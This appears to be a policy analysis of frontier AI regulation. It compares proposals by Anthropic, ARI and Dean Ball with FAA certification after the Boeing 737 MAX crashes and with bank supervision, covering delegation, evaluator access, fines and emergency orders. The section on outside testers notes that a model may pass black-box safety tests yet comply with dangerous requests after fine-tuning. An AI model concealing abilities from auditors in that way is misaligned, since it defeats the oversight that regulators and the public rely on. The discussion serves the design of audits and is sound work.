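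Aviation law also offers a precedent for regulating internal deployment. A prototype needs a certificate to fly even though its design has not yet been approved. Its owner can apply for an experimental airworthiness certificate, which lasts up to three years for research and development. An AI law could likewise require developers to get a limited permit, with conditions on access and monitoring, before their staff began using an unreleased model extensively.

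### Amodei's proposal

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that transparency laws are no longer enough. He compares frontier AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly. He wants governments to require technical tests and audits, and to block or reverse the release of models that do not meet high safety standards. He thinks the comparison may not fit for long, and expects governments to need stricter measures if the most powerful systems come to resemble weaponizable nuclear materials. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* that his ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

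Anthropic published a detailed framework with the essay. The table compares it with the aviation system.

| Aviation layer | Closest part of Anthropic's framework | What the framework leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | Tests for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and automated research that could worsen these | Government approval before every release; detailed technical standards |
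| Production certificate | A security programme for the whole development environment; a named officer responsible for safety; yearly certification of compliance | A quality manual that the government approves; routine government inspections |
| Airworthiness certificate | A new system card if a developer deploys a model with materially weaker safeguards | A regular check that the running service matches the tested version |
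| Operator certificate | Security rules for outsiders with privileged access to models | Duties for the businesses that deploy or host models |

The biggest difference is the type certificate, the FAA approval a new design needs before any airline can fly passengers on it. Under Anthropic's framework, a developer publishes its test results when it releases a model, and an independent evaluator regularly reviews the developer's risk reports. The government can step in if a required document is missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if the developer or evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. Anthropic also lists optional limits on this power. For example, legislators could require the agency to go to court for each remedy and bar it from acting on its own assessment of the risk. With both limits in place, the agency would have far less power over a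 new model than the FAA has over a new aircraft.

Anthropic's framework is closer to US car regulation. Carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards and can sell them without prior approval, and the government can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. The framework would add an outside evaluator, which carmakers don't need, but it has no equivalent of the detailed federal standards for brakes and airbags.

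One of its proposed penalties resembles the FAA's action against Boeing. The AI regulator could bar a developer from deploying further covered models until it corrected a violation. Except in extreme cases, models already in use could stay in service, much as airlines kept flying the 737s that had passed inspection.

Aviation's reporting rules are also much stricter. A company that holds a type certificate must tell the FAA about engine failures, fires and other listed faults within 24 hours of establishing that they occurred, even if nobody was hurt. Anthropic would give developers 15 days to report an incident, but its definition of an incident includes the theft of a model's weights even if no further harm follows, which the state laws leave out.

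Regulators could add the missing layers without copying the whole aviation system. Regular inspections of the developer would probably be the most valuable addition, because outside evaluators would mainly see models and reports and could miss an unrecorded change to the serving systems. Routine government approval of every model would be harder to justify until regulators have better standards. Until then, an AI regulator might have to write special conditions for almost every model, which the FAA does only for the occasional novel feature.

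### David Sacks's objection

David Sacks, an investor who was President Trump's AI adviser, attacked the idea in August 2026 as "a DMV for AI", referring to the state departments of motor vehicles, which issue driving licences and are known for long waits. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Kahn (2026) reports Sacks's argument that models would wait in long queues for testing and approval, and that the United States would fall behind China, which would not accept the same limits. Sacks also argued that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize" and accused Amodei of seeking rules that Anthropic could easily meet and its competitors could not.

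The worry about queues is reasonable if a regulator works at the pace of aircraft certification, but much weaker for 30-day reviews, which a fairly small staff could keep up with. Anthropic's framework also does not make every model wait for government approval. A shortage of qualified evaluators is more likely to slow the process, and Anthropic acknowledges that a mature independent evaluation industry does not yet exist.

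On China, Kahn replies that Chinese rules on labelling data and AI-generated content are already stricter than American ones, and that the United States won the Cold War while strictly regulating nuclear material. The labelling rules only partly answer the objection, because neither they nor China's registration tests, which mostly concern content, restrict dangerous capabilities. An American developer could therefore face safety requirements that a Chinese competitor did not. How much that mattered would depend on how long the requirements delayed the developer and whether it could keep improving its models in the meantime.

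Amodei answered the charge of self-interest by saying that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones. Its proposed thresholds do exempt small developers. Kahn adds that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its many food and labour rules. But opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model. Aviation is a closer and less encouraging comparison, since Boeing and Airbus build nearly all the world's large airliners. The cost of developing an airliner explains much of that, but certification adds to the cost. A new AI company that grew past the thresholds would have to meet requirements that its larger competitors already had teams to handle.

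Sacks's point about centralisation is the hardest to dismiss, because an agency that can block models also influences who can use the most capable ones. The government's shutdown of Anthropic's models in June showed how suddenly officials can use such a power when they have no published standard. Legislators could adopt two of the optional limits Anthropic lists, which would require the agency to treat equally capable models alike and let developers challenge its decisions quickly in court. These limits would make favouritism harder, though judges would still have to rule on technical evidence that experts dispute.

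## Who does the examining

An AI regulator could examine developers with its own staff, authorise some of a developer's employees to act for it, or rely on outside evaluators. The FAA has long authorised employees of aircraft companies to act on its behalf, an arrangement that investigators studied closely after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed.

### How the FAA authorises company staff

Under Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), a unit inside a company makes some of the findings that FAA staff would otherwise make. The FAA's *Become an ODA* lists what the company must submit, including the unit's proposed structure, the experience of its members and a draft procedures manual.

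The FAA can refuse authorisation to a qualified company. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ); Airmen Certification (AC) Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) policy* (2026), the agency considers its workload with the company and whether it has the resources to manage the authorisation. The company's senior managers must also sign an agreement that the unit will act in the public interest in aviation safety.

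The company pays the unit's members, but they answer to the FAA for their delegated work, according to the law firm Adams and Reese. Depending on the type of authorisation, they can determine whether a design meets the standards, or whether a finished aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. They cannot issue a company's original production certificate, and the FAA reserves other decisions, such as exemptions and the approval of unproven technologies.

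A team of FAA specialists oversees each unit. The team watches individual members of the unit at work and audits the unit at intervals that depend on the company's record and the safety impact of its products. The FAA renews an authorisation every two to five years and may suspend or end it at any time.

The agency delegates mainly because it has too few people. In early 2020 it had about 1,340 staff in its aircraft certification service and about 7,500 private designees. Supporters of delegation also argue that engineers who work on new aircraft every day understand the latest technology better than officials who left the industry years ago. An AI regulator would face similar pressure to delegate, since many of the people who best understand frontier models work for the companies that build them.

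### MCAS and the two crashes

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one.

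The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) presents the findings of an 18-month investigation by Democratic staff. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the plane's flight-control software, MCAS, activated wrongly in a simulator, and he found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. Four Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency.

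In June 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes of their meeting, calling it a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee who acted for the FAA agreed to the plan.

In March 2016 Boeing managers approved a stronger version of MCAS, which could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time at low speed, compared with 0.6 degrees in the original design. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who gave permission did not learn about the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval of the redesign with the request to the FAA.

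Boeing did not submit certification documents describing the stronger version, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). Some FAA employees knew about it because they took part in flight tests. But Courthouse News reports that the agency's certification engineers and the staff who approved the level of pilot training told investigators they had not known.

The FAA had originally reserved the right to review MCAS, but late in the certification process it delegated the final approval to Boeing, as Insurance Journal (2020) reports. The agency certified the aircraft on 8 March 2017.

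On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit told the crew how to cut power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain's maintenance report didn't mention this remedy. The next day a different crew counteracted MCAS more than 20 times in the same aircraft before it crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another false reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later.

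### What delegation caused and what it did not

Delegation made it easier for important information to stay inside Boeing. In 2015 a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016 an authorised employee raised concerns about MCAS activating repeatedly, but did not pass them to the FAA. In a Boeing survey that year, 39 percent of the authorised employees who responded had felt "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The Department of Transportation's inspector general later found that the structure of Boeing's unit did not ensure that its members were adequately independent.

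In many cases, however, these employees broke no rule by staying silent. The inspector general also concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, so better compliance with it would not have been enough. FAA guidance dealt poorly with new technology in an old design, and the agency didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

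Other causes had little to do with who signed the approval. Boeing designed MCAS to rely on one sensor and assumed that pilots, most of whom had never heard of the system, could cope if it failed. FAA flight-test staff did not make sure that their colleagues knew about the stronger version of MCAS. The FAA also excused Boeing from installing a modern cockpit alert system, which might have reduced the pilots' confusion. On the Boeing 787, FAA managers overruled their own experts about lightning protection.

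If the FAA had kept the final review of MCAS, its engineers would have had more reason to question the single sensor. But they might still have assessed the weaker version, because nobody had told them about the change. Late delegation probably removed one good chance to find the fault, though it is hard to know whether the FAA would have found it.

Direct testing by an agency can fail too. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing inappropriately influenced the FAA's own simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Those tests were part of the recertification that followed the two crashes.

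### The 2020 law and the return of Boeing's authority

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers of large aircraft to tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a pilot's command, including how the system could fail. Except for routine tasks, the FAA cannot delegate approval of a feature whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic until it has checked the assumptions about how people will respond. The FAA must also approve new members of the units that certify these aircraft.

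The Act bars companies from interfering with unit members and protects members' right to speak directly to the agency. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Improvements Regarding Interference with Unit Member (UMs)* (2021) gave temporary instructions on both points, and in 2025 the FAA included provisions of the Act in its main ODA procedures. Members now receive training on interference and must report any they experience to the unit's administrator or the FAA.

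The FAA also took back some of Boeing's work. During the MAX's 2020 recertification, it made the findings on the design changes itself, according to HSToday. The FAA (2026) says it performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors for the MAX 7, a smaller version it approved in August 2026.

Boeing's unit also lost the authority to issue airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and for 787s in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some of these aircraft in alternating weeks. The FAA (2026) found that production quality was comparable whether it or Boeing had issued the certificates, and returned the authority for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft on 20 July 2026. The agency's administrator said Boeing was "doing much better" (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737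 MAX, 787 planes*).

Alternating weeks between the two groups was a sensible way to test a delegate, because both did the same job on similar aircraft. The comparison could not reveal faults that both groups tended to miss, such as bolts hidden behind a cabin panel. It also provides little evidence of how well Boeing's unit would judge another system like MCAS, because the fault in MCAS lay in the approved design.

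### Government examiners and accredited verifiers

In ARI's blueprint for a federal AI law, all examiners would initially work for the government. Evaluation teams would test models, and a standing team modelled on the Federal Reserve's teams at the largest banks would examine each developer's safety practices. The government would fund the work and might use the special hiring and pay rules of a national laboratory.

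ARI expects the number of examinations to outgrow the government's staff eventually. It would then bring in private verifiers, one area of risk at a time, once a senior official had certified that enough competent ones existed:

- In phase one, the government carries out every examination.
- In phase two, the government and a private verifier each examine the developer. The developer chooses its verifier from those the government has accredited.
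- In phase three, two accredited verifiers examine the developer. The developer chooses one and the government assigns the other.

Even in phase three, the government would do some of the examinations in every area to keep its staff skilled. Private verifiers could check whether a developer followed its safety framework, but only the government could decide whether the framework was adequate or impose a penalty. A large difference between two examiners' results would prompt a review.

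Developers would pay for private examinations through a fund run by the regulator, so verifiers would not depend on developers for payment. ARI would also rotate examiners, restrict moves between examiners and developers, and limit the share of a verifier's revenue that could come from one company.

The limit on revenue from any one client could be hard to meet in such a small industry. If it were 20 percent, a verifier with no other business would need at least five clients, which might be most of the developers the law covered. ARI would adjust the limit to the size of the market, but a higher limit would give each client more influence over the verifier. Verifiers could stay within a low limit by also testing AI systems for banks or hospitals, as long as the regulator checked that this work did not create new conflicts of interest.

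### Private certifiers and regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, proposes that governments set the results they want and require AI companies to buy oversight from licensed private regulators. These regulators would compete to find better methods.

Dean Ball, who co-wrote the argument for firm-based regulation, proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government body would license private organisations to write safety standards and certify developers. A developer could choose a certifier, which would audit it periodically. In return, the developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by other people's misuse of its models. The certifier would decide whether the developer met the standards, and the government could revoke the licence of a certifier that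 ignored violations.

A certifier that depends on developers for business has a reason to be lenient. The threat of losing its licence somewhat discourages this, but officials need enough expertise to recognise undeserved certificates. A government might also hesitate to revoke a licence if this would suddenly expose several large companies to lawsuits.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that it matters who chooses and pays auditors. Factories there had chosen and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In the experiment, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013), auditors were instead assigned at random and paid from a central fund, and some of their readings were rechecked. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show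 which mattered most, and pollution is easier to remeasure than the risk from an AI model. It still supports ARI's plan for a central fund and government-assigned verifiers over a system in which developers alone choose their verifiers.

ARI also rejects legal protection for developers that pass an examination. Ball's proposal uses that protection to give companies a reason to volunteer, which a compulsory system does not need. If a developer were certified by mistake, the protection could leave injured people with no one to sue, particularly if the certifier were protected too.

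### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within the company. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) quotes him describing their access as "ongoing" and "employee-like". They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trained them. In November Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators, and he included them in his outline for a federal law.

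Amodei compared the evaluators with bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. Karpf objects that supervisors are in banks because the government requires it and can punish a bank that resists. Under a voluntary arrangement, Anthropic could withdraw the evaluators' access. Amodei's definition doesn't specify who pays the evaluators or who receives their reports.

Karpf also doubts that evaluators could stay independent while sitting beside much better-paid colleagues. He cites advertisements for entry-level jobs at Anthropic with salaries of around $400,000. If evaluators earned a fifth of that, or $80,000, many would probably apply to join the company. If they earned as much as its staff, Karpf expects that the money would come from people with a stake in Anthropic's success.

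These are good reasons to change the terms of the access, but not to give it up. An evaluator who is present every week is more likely to notice an unannounced change than one who tests a model just before release. A law could make the access compulsory, fund the evaluators through a levy on developers and let the regulator choose them. National banks pay fees that fund their supervisors at the OCC, but they don't choose the examiners.

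Evaluators would also need a legal right to tell the regulator about a danger without the developer's permission. Otherwise, like the Boeing employees who knew about the simulator test, they could have excellent access but no clear duty to share what they had learned.

### Internal audit

A developer can also have its own employees check its safety work. Jonas Schuett, in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), describes a team independent of senior management that reports directly to the board. The team would assess whether the company's risk controls worked, and staff could bring concerns to it. The company would pay the auditors, and the board would decide what to do about their findings.

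Internal auditors can see confidential research without creating a new security risk, and can revisit a problem repeatedly. But Schuett warns that senior management may capture them. Their reports also do little for the public if the board shares management's wish to launch quickly. A regulator could make internal audit more useful by requiring the company to hand over the reports and explain why it rejected any recommendation.

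The following table compares these arrangements with the FAA's.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the examiner | Access | Who makes the final finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA's ODA | Company | Company, with FAA approval where required | An employee's | The unit on delegated matters; the FAA on the rest |
| ARI, phase one | Government | Government | Models and safety practices | Government |
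| ARI, phases two and three | Developer, through a central fund, for private verifiers | Developer and government | What each examination requires | Government |
| Ball's certifiers | Developer, most likely | Developer, from a licensed list | What the certifier's audit requires | Certifier |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Unspecified in Amodei's definition | Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | None is binding on Anthropic |
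| Internal audit | Developer | Developer's board or management | An employee's | Developer's board |

### How much outside testers can see

An outside tester's findings depend heavily on what the developer lets the tester see. Stephen Casper and colleagues compared several levels of access in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). With black-box access, a tester can only send requests to a model and read its answers. With white-box access, the tester can also study the weights and internal calculations, and fine-tune the model to look for hidden abilities. Grey-box access lies between the two. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access, which covers information about how the company built and deployed the model, such as its training data, documentation and internal test results.

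Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests alone are too weak for a rigorous audit. A model may refuse a dangerous request in every test but comply after a little fine-tuning, which a black-box tester might never discover. Developers worry that wider access could leak their weights or trade secrets. They can reduce that risk by having testers work on their secure computers, though testers then need a way to confirm they are examining the right model.

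The MAX case shows that documents can matter as much as tests. FAA staff flew on the test flights, but the engineers responsible for certification lacked the papers describing the stronger MCAS. An AI evaluator could have full access to a model's weights and still not know that the company planned to connect the model to new tools after the evaluation. The regulator should therefore guarantee evaluators access to development records and deployment plans along with the model.

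### A checklist for delegating AI examinations

A legislature that wants to let company staff or private evaluators act for an AI regulator should be able to answer four questions, each drawn from a failure in the MAX case.

- **Can the company punish an examiner for bad news?** The regulator should approve appointments and dismissals, and examiners should be able to contact it directly. It should also run its own anonymous survey about pressure every year. Congress obtained Boeing's 2016 survey from a whistleblower.
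- **Must the company disclose changes to everyone who relied on the earlier version?** If a developer gives a model new tools or weakens a filter after an examination, it should send the examiners a description of the change and say which earlier findings it might affect. Telling one official should not be enough, because FAA staff did not all share what they knew about MCAS.
- **Which decisions can the regulator never delegate?** These should include whether safeguards against catastrophic harm are adequate, whether to grant an exemption, and whether a feature is new enough to need closer review. Boeing had a financial reason to present MCAS as part of an older system. The regulator should also have to give written reasons if it delegates a review that it had planned to do itself.
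- **Can the regulator repeat the work?** It needs its own staff, computers and access to models. Suppose a delegate runs 50 tests and gets two of them badly wrong. If the regulator repeats ten at random, it has about a 36 percent chance of repeating at least one of the faulty tests. If it repeats 25, the chance is about 76 percent. It should therefore always repeat the tests for the gravest dangers and use random checks for the others.

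## Enforcement when there are only a few frontier firms

When an examiner finds a serious problem, the regulator can act against the model, the company or both. It can block a model's release, suspend a model already in use, or order a recall. It can also fine the company, order it to fix a fault, limit its growth, remove its managers or, as a last resort, take away its licence.

| Sanction | When it works best | Main weakness |
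|---|---|---|
| Refuse a release | The danger lies in one model that outsiders don't yet have | Staff may go on using the model inside the company |
| Suspend or recall a model | The developer hosts the model and can switch it off | Customers lose a service, and the same fault may return in the next model |
| Fine | The violation is clear and over | The company may treat the fine as a business cost |
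| Order to fix a fault | The company knows how to fix it | Someone has to check the repair |
| Limit on growth or new releases | The fault lies in how the company works | Existing models stay in use |
| Removal of a manager | One person is responsible | The successor may behave in the same way |
| Loss of licence | Everything else has failed | Customers may depend on the company |

A regulator needs the power to recall models as well as fine developers, because a fine does not immediately stop people from using a dangerous model. It still needs fines for failures that a recall does not address, such as a developer's careless handling of passwords.

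Revoking a developer's licence or removing its managers would need new law. No American developer currently holds a safety licence that a regulator could revoke. New York's disclosure statement is the closest thing to one, but the Act gives no safety grounds for rejecting a statement. A regulator also could not count on shareholders to replace a reckless manager. At Anthropic, a trust elects and removes a majority of the directors, and a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1 percent of the vote on most other matters, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Legislators who want a regulator to be able to remove managers will have to write that power into the statute.

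### How bank regulators escalate

US bank regulators usually begin in private. Examiners give the board a list of faults, known as "matters requiring attention", and expect the bank to fix them on schedule. If it doesn't, the regulator can lower its rating or ask it to sign a memorandum of understanding, which courts do not enforce. The next step is a formal order, which is usually public and legally binding. The regulator can fine a bank more than $2 million a day for the worst knowing violations. It can also bar individuals from banking if it proves misconduct. Finally, the authorities can close the bank or end its deposit insurance.

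Congress made some of these steps compulsory in 1991, after regulators had let many failing savings institutions stay open too long. A bank with too little capital must file a plan to restore it and faces limits on growth. If its tangible equity falls to 2 percent of its assets, regulators generally have 90 days to take it over or justify a different course.

AI has no measure as simple as a bank's capital ratio, but a law could base enforcement on how many days overdue a company is in addressing a serious finding. For example, the regulator would have to publish the order after 30 days and bar new releases after 60. Officials would then have less freedom to spare a favoured company.

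Wells Fargo's case shows how much the choice of sanction matters. In 2016 the authorities fined the bank $185 million, about three days of its profit for the year, because its staff had opened accounts without customers' permission. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred it from growing beyond its end-of-2017 size of roughly $1.95 trillion in assets until it improved its governance and controls. The bank also agreed to replace four directors. In 2020 the OCC barred its former chief executive from banking for life.

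The Federal Reserve did not lift the growth limit until June 2025. A seven-year limit clearly hurts more than a fine equal to three days' profit, but the bank still operated with inadequate controls for much of that time. At OpenAI's recent pace, a developer would finish about 40 flagship models in seven years. An AI regulator would need much shorter deadlines, with a harsher step ready if the company missed them.

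A limit on growth could still be powerful in AI, as the cap on Boeing's production was in aviation. Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17 billion in the third, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). If a ban on new models had halved that increase, the company would have taken in $2.7 billion less in the third quarter.

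### Fines beside a leading developer's revenue

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue averaged about $7.7 million an hour, an annual rate of $68 billion. The next table compares that with the maximum fines under each law.

| Law | Maximum fine | Time Anthropic takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| New York, RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
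| New York, RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 11 days, or about $2 billion |

The EU AI Act's better-known maximum fine of 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover applies to prohibited practices such as certain kinds of social scoring, not to breaches of model providers' duties.

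Both states considered larger fines. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says New York's original limits were $10 million and $30 million. California's legislators also reduced SB 53's maximum from $10 million, according to the California State Assembly. The vetoed SB 1047 would have capped penalties at 10 percent of the cost of computing for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. For a $500 million training run, those limits would have been $50 million and $150 million.

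A developer could easily gain more than $1 million by breaking the law. If skipping a required assessment let Anthropic avoid a week's delay that would have cost it 1 percent of that week's revenue, the company would gain about $13 million. If it had a one-in-four chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $52 million to make the violation unprofitable.

Prosecutors might be able to count several violations, but even 100 violations of SB 53 would bring at most $100 million in fines, or 13 hours of revenue. The law's text in AGORA doesn't make each day a separate violation, and its penalty section covers only large frontier developers. A smaller developer that concealed an incident would therefore owe no fine under that section, though the attorney general might have a case under another law.

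A developer facing a lawsuit risks more than fines. If it is a public company, it also has to worry about investors, and business customers may hesitate to buy from a developer that lied about safety. These risks probably deter open defiance more than the fines do, but they matter less for a violation that the company expects to keep secret.

The European fine is large enough to matter, but it is based on the previous financial year's turnover. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier. If a company's annual revenue grew that fast, a fine of 3 percent of last year's turnover would be 0.25 percent of this year's, or less than a day's revenue. A law could avoid this lag by using the most recent four quarters.

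Revenue is a better basis for fines than profit. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, largely because computing cost more. A fine based on third-quarter operating profit would have been zero, although Nolan reports that the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit.

Anthropic proposes penalties that grow with global revenue and with repeated violations, but it gives no percentages. Suppose a legislature chose 0.5 percent for a first violation, 1 percent for a second and 2 percent for a third. A company with $68 billion of revenue would owe $340 million, then $680 million, then $1.36 billion. One with $600 million would owe $3 million, then $6 million, then $12 million. As a share of revenue, a flat fine of $1 million would be more than 100 times as large for the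 smaller company as for the larger one.

### Blocking powers and emergency orders

Anthropic's proposal would also let an agency restrict models, but only after one of four listed violations, such as a missing risk report. Its optional safeguards against overreach could leave a gap if legislators used them to bar the agency from acting on its own assessment. For example, a government laboratory might discover that a model can help design a dangerous virus after the developer has published every required document and its evaluator has found no significant risk. The agency could not then order the developer to restrict the model unless the developer or the evaluator changed its conclusion.

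ARI proposes an emergency power that the government could use in response to danger, even if no rule had been violated. Senior officials named in the statute could halt development, internal use or release, order particular precautions, or recall a model. An order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If it did, the order would stay in force during an expedited review, but would lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

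The three-day limit would make it much harder for officials to stop a model first and look for reasons later. Under it, the government would have had to go to court by 15 June 2026 to keep its shutdown of Fable 5 in force, but the order lasted until the end of the month. Three days is enough to repeat some tests, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest hacking test took 15.4 hours and testers can do many runs at once. Assessing a biological danger that needs laboratory work may take longer.

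The statute should bar officials from reissuing the same order every 72 hours without new evidence. It should also say who can start a dispute over a developer's safeguards, because ARI would halt further development or deployment until the dispute was resolved. An official who could start one without strong evidence might stop a model for months without using the emergency power.

Anthropic's framework proposes a similar compromise for imminent catastrophic risks. An agency that would normally have to sue could impose a temporary remedy, which would expire after a set period unless a court upheld it. The two proposals could be combined. Ordinary violations would lead to fines and bans on new models, and the emergency power would be reserved for dangers that can't wait for a lawsuit.

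### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiries

The federal government can already take some action against developers under consumer law. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation begun that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Each company received 50 pages of demands covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that on 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. It said that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not name them.

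The FTC can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices without a compute threshold or a definition of a frontier model, and it can ask about everything a company has told its customers. If a developer advertised a safeguard that it had switched off, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive.

The agency usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive act. It normally obtains an order governing the company's future conduct, and can seek penalties if the company breaks that order. In 2019, for example, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9 percent of its previous year's revenue, to settle charges that it had violated a 2012 privacy order.

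Regulators can also apply consumer law to a model. In 2021 the FTC required Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. Anthropic has warned investors that the current investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

But this power is a poor substitute for a safety law. If a developer promises little, the FTC has little to enforce. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments. That is sensible legal advice, but it could leave the public with fewer promises. Consumer law is also weak against a dangerous model that a company uses only internally and has never described to customers.

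Anthropic told investors that it expected to remain the target of disproportionate government scrutiny, but the FTC may just have started with the companies that had disclosed incidents. With so few developers, outsiders will often find it hard to tell whether a regulator chose its order of investigation for sensible or political reasons, and published criteria for opening a case would help.

### Supervising a handful of companies

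Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American frontier developers, so a regulator could keep a permanent team at each. Fifteen people at each of six companies would be a staff of 90, costing about $27 million a year at $300,000 per person. Each team would learn which systems its company used and notice changes between formal reviews.

Permanent teams can still miss a lot. The OCC had dozens of examiners assigned to JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in one unit lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives. A Senate investigation found that the unit had broken its risk limits more than 330 times in four months. The bank had withheld some information from the OCC, but the OCC had also failed to follow up on breaches shown in reports it received. An AI team would need people whose job was to read the routine logs and investigate anything unusual.

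#### The threat of closure

A regulator can close a small bank over a weekend and let another bank take its customers. Closing one of six frontier developers would disrupt far more businesses and might hand a large share of the market to the other five. The developer would know this, so the threat of closure might not deter it.

Governments have faced the same difficulty with large banks. In 2012 HSBC paid about $1.9 billion to settle American charges over money laundering and sanctions violations, and avoided a criminal conviction. A 2016 report by Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee found that Justice Department leaders had rejected an internal recommendation to prosecute, partly because they feared the effect on the financial system.

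Since the financial crisis, the largest US banks have had to write "living wills", plans for how they could fail without bringing down others. A developer could likewise have to show how its customers would move to an older model or a competitor's, and who would guard its weights if it closed. Regular practice with a few volunteer customers would show whether the plan worked. Suspending the developer would then do less harm to the public, so a regulator's threat to do it would be more believable.

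#### Few companies to compare

Bank supervisors often examine the same subject at several banks to see which ones fall behind. Eight US banks are on the international list of those whose failure could threaten the global system, so comparison is possible even in a small group. But comparison works badly when all the firms have the same weakness. Before the 2008 crisis, many of the largest banks held too little capital, so none of them would have looked unusual beside the rest. Similarly, if five of six AI developers failed to monitor their internal agents properly, a supervisor comparing them might conclude that the sixth was overcautious.

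An AI regulator should therefore compare developers with a fixed standard as well as with each other. It could also compare them with firms in other industries on matters such as password security and staff vetting, where banks and defence contractors have long experience.

#### Capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator starts to serve the companies it supervises instead of the public. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to examine what it had done wrong before the financial crisis. He found that its supervisors deferred too much to the banks and that staff were afraid to disagree with their superiors. Carmen Segarra, whom the New York Fed assigned to examine Goldman Sachs in 2011, later alleged that the New York Fed had fired her for refusing to change a finding critical of the bank. The New York Fed denied this.

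The danger could be greater in AI because examiners would depend on a few companies for technical knowledge, and those companies would be their most likely future employers. ARI's plan to rotate examiners would help, but if new examiners take six months to understand a company's systems and leave after three years, they spend a sixth of their time learning. Staggering the moves, so that a third of the team changes each year, would preserve more knowledge.

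ARI would also end the regime after nine years unless Congress renewed it, and the Government Accountability Office would review the regime first. The deadline would force legislators to look for signs of capture, but large developers could also use it to lobby for weaker rules.

#### Protected incumbents

Rules can protect large companies even when regulators are honest. If compliance costs $30 million a year, it takes 0.04 percent of revenue from a developer with $68 billion and 5 percent from one with $600 million. Exempting small companies only postpones this cost until they grow.

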